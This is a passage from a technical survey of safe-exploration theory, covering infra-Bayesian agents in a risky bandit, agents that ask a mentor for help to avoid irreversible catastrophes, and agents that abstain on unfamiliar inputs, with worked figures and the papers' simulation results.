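Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on a problem where a mistake can bring a large loss. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000.

Every agent had the same even prior over which arm was better. The Bayesian agents also assigned a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated "safe" and "risky" as a set and assumed the worse of the two. The infra-Bayesian agent and one Bayesian agent were *greedy*, always taking the action that looked best for the next step. The other Bayesian agent used Thompson sampling. Regret here means ordinary regret.

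| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
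| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The regret figures imply that each run had 100 steps and that, in risky worlds, a pull of the trapped arm caused a catastrophe with probability 0.01. If a catastrophe loses 1,000 and has probability c, a pull of the trapped arm earns 1,000c − 0.4 less on average than a pull of the other arm. The regrets in risky worlds are multiples of 9.6, which gives c = 0.01. The highest regret is 960 in risky worlds, where a wrong pull loses 9.6 on average, and 40 in safe worlds, where it loses 0.4. Dividing either maximum by the loss per wrong pull gives 100 steps.

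A Bayesian agent that expects 1% of worlds to be risky values the better-looking arm at about 0.6 per pull, so it keeps pulling that arm until the first catastrophe. In risky worlds, this happens within 100 pulls 63% of the time. The infra-Bayesian agent's rate is 4% because it has to pull both arms a few times to learn which one to avoid. In safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent makes the wrong choice on 99 of the 100 steps in the median run.

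The Bayesian's failure depends on how far off its prior is. Avoiding the better-looking arm gains 9.6 per pull in a risky world and loses 0.4 in a safe one, so it is better on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky. A greedy Bayesian that assigned a prior probability of 5% to risky worlds would also have begun by avoiding that arm. The infra-Bayesian agent behaves much like a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior, as Wald's theorem would suggest, but has the advantage that nobody had to estimate the probability of a risky world correctly. When only 1% of worlds are risky, this caution leads to higher average regret, roughly 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 7 for the greedy Bayesian, including the rare risky runs.

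The experiment shows that the method works in a small problem and protects against a badly wrong prior. It doesn't test the case for which Kosoy and Appel developed the theory, because every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world. The risky arm also isn't a trap in the strict sense. An agent can't earn back 1,000 within 100 steps, but it still has the same options as before. Over a million steps, the misinformed Bayesian would lose about 960 on average before its first catastrophe corrected its beliefs, or about 0.001 per step. If the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding the better arm in a safe world, it would lose about 400,000.

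## Asking for help or abstaining in unfamiliar situations, since 2024

Infra-Bayesianism leaves the problem of traps unsolved. Benjamin Plaut, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and several co-authors have returned to the idea of a mentor, but their agents use the similarity between situations rather than a prior over environments. If a doctor has told such an agent that it is safe to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the agent takes this as evidence about a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. It needs to ask again only when it meets something unfamiliar.

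### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only task is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an *input*, a list of n numbers describing its situation, and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T rounds without one.

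The agent never sees these payoffs, because in reality one can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is

log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs),

where both face the same inputs. A regret of 0.01 means that the agent's chance of survival is about 1% lower than the mentor's, in relative terms.

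Sublinear regret would be far too weak a goal here. A regret of 1/√T per round adds up to √T over T rounds. Over a million rounds that is 1,000, and the agent's chance of survival would then be e^(−1000) times the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero as T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T. Agents with longer horizons can have smaller total regret because they can be more careful from the first round, even though total regret can't shrink during the run of any one agent with a perfect mentor.

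The agent can reuse answers because of an assumption called *local generalisation*. Suppose the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did at another input x′. Its payoff then differs from the payoff of the mentor's action for x by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, copying the old answer adds at most 0.001 to the risk. The assumption excludes some versions of the two-button problem. If two rooms are only 0.001 apart and the fatal button in one is the safe button in the other, L must be at least 1,000, and the regret bounds grow in proportion to L.

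### Why a mentor and similarity are not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that these two kinds of help aren't enough. In their example, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. They divide the interval into f equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other has a small risk that is highest in the middle and zero at the edges. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. The agent therefore can't use an answer in one section to work out which action is safe in another.

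With L = 1, a wrong action has an average risk of 1/(4f). Suppose there are a million sections and the agent may ask 10,000 questions in 100 million rounds. It can ask about at most 1% of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it takes about 50 million wrong actions, each with an average risk of one in 4 million. These risks add up to about 12, so the agent's chance of survival is about 1 in 240,000, even though the mentor never makes a mistake.

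In general, if the agent asks at most q questions on average, its worst-case regret is at least of order L√(T/(q + 1)). If q grows more slowly than T, this bound goes to infinity, and in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

### Limiting the mentor's policy

In this example, the mentor's policy can follow any pattern across the sections. The positive theorem rules this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

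When there are two actions, one measure of a policy class's complexity is its *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class produce every possible combination of actions. For example, suppose the class contains the policy "operate if the spot is larger than s millimetres" for each value of s. For a single spot, some of these policies operate and others don't. For two spots of different sizes, no policy operates on the smaller one and leaves the larger one alone, so the VC dimension is 1. The class in the impossibility proof has VC dimension f, which grows without limit as T does.

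A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are *smooth*, meaning that an adversary may choose the probabilities of the next input but can't make any region more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If the adversary can choose the exact input, the class must meet the much stricter condition of having a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force even the best deterministic learner to make. The class of cut-off rules for spots has an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can always present a spot in the middle of the range where the cut-off might still lie.

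Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that has total regret at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to logarithmic factors, and asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. Ordinary online learning, where no single mistake matters much, needs the same conditions on the policy class, so in this sense avoiding catastrophe is no harder, given a mentor and local generalisation.

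### Asking only when it matters

The algorithm keeps a finite set of policies that approximate the class, and gives each a weight. Slightly simplified, each round goes as follows:

1. The agent picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks up that policy's action.
2. It finds the most similar stored input for which the mentor chose this action.
3. If that input is further away than a threshold r, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the input with the answer.
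4. Otherwise, it takes the policy's action.
5. With a small probability p it asks in any case, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor.

The weights keep the number of wrong actions low, and the threshold limits the harm each one can do. If the agent takes an action that the mentor wouldn't, the mentor has taken that same action at some input within distance r, so the added risk is at most L × r. For n = 1, L = 1 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best settings are r = 0.0001 and p = 0.1. The agent then takes about 100 wrong actions, which add a total risk of about 0.01.

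Questions become rare for two reasons. The probability p of a random question shrinks as the horizon grows, from 10% for a million rounds to 1% for a trillion. Questions about unfamiliar inputs run out because only so many inputs can fit in a limited region while all being more than r apart, about 10,000 in the example. The agent may still ask about an input close to a stored one if it was about to take a different action. The proof bounds these extra questions by the number of times the agent's policy is wrong, which the weights already keep low.

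The algorithm doesn't need L as an input, but it takes far too much computation. With a VC dimension of 2 and the settings above, the approximating set may need up to 170 billion policies, and the agent has to keep a weight for each.

### From safety to high reward

An agent might avoid catastrophe but achieve nothing else. The 2024 paper therefore ended with the open problem of whether an agent can have sublinear regret while asking a sublinear number of questions in an MDP that has traps and never resets. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can, even with infinitely many states, if the agent only has to match its mentor.

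They define regret as the expected total reward of a mentor acting alone from the same starting state, minus the agent's expected total reward. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1. Permanent losses therefore count in full, unlike in asymptotic optimality or in the regret bound of Ebtekar and Cohen.

The algorithm is nearly the same as before. Local generalisation now applies to the environment's transitions, so copying the mentor's action from a state at distance d changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L × d. The conditions on the policy class and the smoothness of the states still apply. Regret and the number of questions are then both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors.

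The proof derives the reward guarantee from the safety guarantee by limiting how far the agent's trajectory can depart from the mentor's. With n = 1, L = 1 and a million steps, the new settings lead to roughly 32 wrong actions, each of which changes the next state's probabilities by at most 0.001. The agent therefore has at most about a 3.2% chance of ever reaching a state the mentor wouldn't have reached. Even if it then enters Hell immediately, it loses at most a million steps of reward, so this risk adds at most 32,000 to its expected regret. Each wrong action also loses up to one step's reward, which adds up to 32 more. Plaut and colleagues call the first part *state-based* regret and the second *action-based* regret.

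The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including failing to enter Heaven when the mentor would have entered it. The argument needs this generality because an agent could avoid catastrophe in one particular MDP by standing still.

Staying close to the mentor's path also helps with Taylor's example of the half-built reactor, because the agent will rarely hand the mentor a situation that the mentor wouldn't have got into alone. But staying close also means the agent can hardly do better than the mentor.

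The rates become very weak as the number of dimensions n grows, because the mentor's answers must cover the whole state space. The table below ignores constants and logarithmic factors, and its figures apply both to regret per step and to the share of steps on which the agent asks a question.

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Bound after a million steps | Steps until the bound falls to 10% |
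|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could spare the agent many of these questions.

### How the assumptions differ from delegative learning

Kosoy's delegative agent also asks for help in MDPs with traps, but it needs different knowledge and aims higher.

| | Kosoy (2019) | Plaut and colleagues |
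|---|---|---|
| Environment | One of a finite list of finite MDPs | An MDP that may have infinitely many states |
| What the agent knows | The list, including how the advisor behaves in each MDP | A class containing the mentor's policy, and distances between states |
| What the advisor or mentor must do | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Follow a fixed policy from the class |
| Does the agent need to see rewards? | Yes | No |
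| Standard of comparison | The best policy | The mentor |

Suppose two safe jobs pay 0.5 and 1 per step. If the advisor takes the better job one time in ten, Kosoy's agent eventually earns nearly 1. If a mentor always takes the worse job, Plaut and colleagues' agent learns to earn 0.5 and has almost no regret by their measure. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover that mentor because the mentor never acts optimally.

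However, unlike Kosoy's advisor, a mentor is allowed to make fatal mistakes. The agent then runs about the same risk as its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor gains little safety. Plaut and colleagues answer that in high-stakes applications, people should use a mentor who is almost always safe, and should perhaps avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

Also in 2019, Maillard and colleagues let an agent ask for trial runs from its current state. Their bound depends on how bad an irreversible action can be. According to Plaut and colleagues, both the regret and the number of trial runs grow linearly in the worst case.

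### Doing nothing when nobody can help

There may be too few people to supervise every AI system, and help may arrive too late. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore drops the mentor and lets the agent do nothing instead of asking for help. In each round, the agent sees an input and either *abstains*, for a reward of 0, or *commits*, following a policy it already has. That policy works well in familiar situations but may fail badly elsewhere.

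The inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The origin represents a fully familiar input, where committing has a positive reward. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The agent sees the reward with random noise after committing, but learns nothing when it abstains. Regret measures how far the agent's reward falls short of what it would get by making the better choice in every round.

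Two theorems show why the agent has to be cautious and when caution isn't enough. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms have this problem because they begin by trying every action once.

The other theorem concerns inputs that are all at distance T from the origin, so none is familiar. Suppose L = 1 and T = 1,000. In one world committing always gives 1, and in another it always gives −999. An agent that never commits loses 1,000 in the first world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. As with the two buttons, the agent has no evidence before it first commits, so its expected regret is about 500 or more in at least one of the worlds. The option to abstain doesn't help, because abstaining forever in the first world loses about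 as much as committing once in the second.

### A trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm does well when enough inputs are close to familiar ones. It works as follows:

1. The agent draws a ball around the origin with radius ln T, and divides it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If an input lies outside these cubes, it abstains.
3. If an input lies in one of the cubes, it commits, unless earlier rewards there already show that committing is harmful. To show this, even the highest reward consistent with the data must be below 0.

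Inside the ball, the agent is as optimistic as UCRL2, so its caution comes entirely from the radius. With a million rounds the radius is 13.8, so with L = 1 a commitment inside the ball loses at most about 14, which is little compared with a million rounds of possible reward. An agent that runs for more rounds uses a larger ball because a larger loss is still small relative to its total possible reward.

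The expected regret is at most of order

(L + s²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · (share of inputs further away than ln T),

where s measures the size of the noise. The first term is what the agent loses while it learns which cubes are harmful, and the second is what it may lose by abstaining outside the ball. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the share outside the ball goes to zero as T grows, so regret is sublinear.

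The bound can remain uninformative for a long time. With n = 1 and all constants set to 1, the first term alone stays above T until about 25 million rounds, and an agent that never commits loses at most T. The agent also needs to know L and the size of the noise, and its trusted region never expands in response to good results. Liaw and Plaut suggest that success in a cube could justify enlarging the region around it, which would make the method resemble Kosoy's expanding safety envelope.

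### The simulations

Liaw and Plaut compared their algorithm with always committing, always abstaining, and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that explores without regard to distance. The inputs were single numbers from either a normal distribution with variance 5 or a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often. The reward for committing on input x was either always 1 or 1 − |x|. They ran each algorithm ten times, with horizons of up to 500,000 rounds.

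When committing always gave a reward of 1, both learning algorithms did well. When the reward was 1 − |x| and the inputs were normally distributed, Lipschitz UCB1 still did well because extreme inputs were rare. When the inputs were Cauchy-distributed instead, it did terribly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit.

The set-up explains the size of the difference. With Cauchy inputs and a reward of 1 − |x|, always abstaining loses about 0.28 per round, or 140,000 over 500,000 rounds. In half of runs of that length, at least one input is more than 459,000 from the origin. Committing on that input alone loses over three times as much as never committing.

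The cautious algorithm loses reward when the policy is in fact good everywhere. About 4.8% of Cauchy inputs fall outside the ball at this horizon, so the algorithm gives up roughly 24,000 of the 500,000 available. The radius grows only with the logarithm of T, so halving that share would require a horizon of about 250 billion rounds.

These are four simple one-dimensional problems, chosen to illustrate the theory. Liaw and Plaut found no existing risk-sensitive algorithm to compare fairly with theirs, so the experiment mainly shows their algorithm's advantage over one with no caution.

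They also acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable at every horizon. A loss of 459,000 is ruinous over 500,000 rounds but negligible over a trillion. But a press that leads to Hell loses the whole future, however long that is, and the regret bound doesn't cover it.

The model also needs an action that is always safe. A system that reads X-rays can leave a difficult image for later, but a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation. In the original two-button problem, an agent that does nothing for a minute goes to Hell.

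### Which situations are similar?

All three papers rely on distances between inputs that reflect differences in danger. If the risk from a spot jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares spots only by size will wrongly treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same case. A better description would put them far apart. Plaut and colleagues point out that their agent doesn't need the description, only the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant input in its memory. They think finding this distance is easier than building the whole description, but it still requires someone or something to recognise the important difference between the two spots.

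The closest practical problem in machine learning is *out-of-distribution detection*, or recognising inputs unlike those a system has learned from. Researchers have studied it extensively, but Plaut and colleagues say it is unknown whether the standard methods measure the kind of distance their theorem needs. The proofs also assume that the agent computes distances perfectly, a demanding assumption for a safety guarantee because an agent that mistakes an unfamiliar danger for a familiar situation won't ask for help or abstain.

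Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does not need distances, but its Bayesian computations are rarely tractable. Plaut and colleagues used distances partly to avoid that problem, though they think it is too early to give up on Bayesian methods.

People also learn caution from accidents they survive. Someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may handle food more carefully afterwards. Plaut and colleagues name this as a possible way to learn without a mentor, but their model doesn't include it. It would also depend on similarity, since an accident someone survives is a useful warning only if the fatal ones resemble it.
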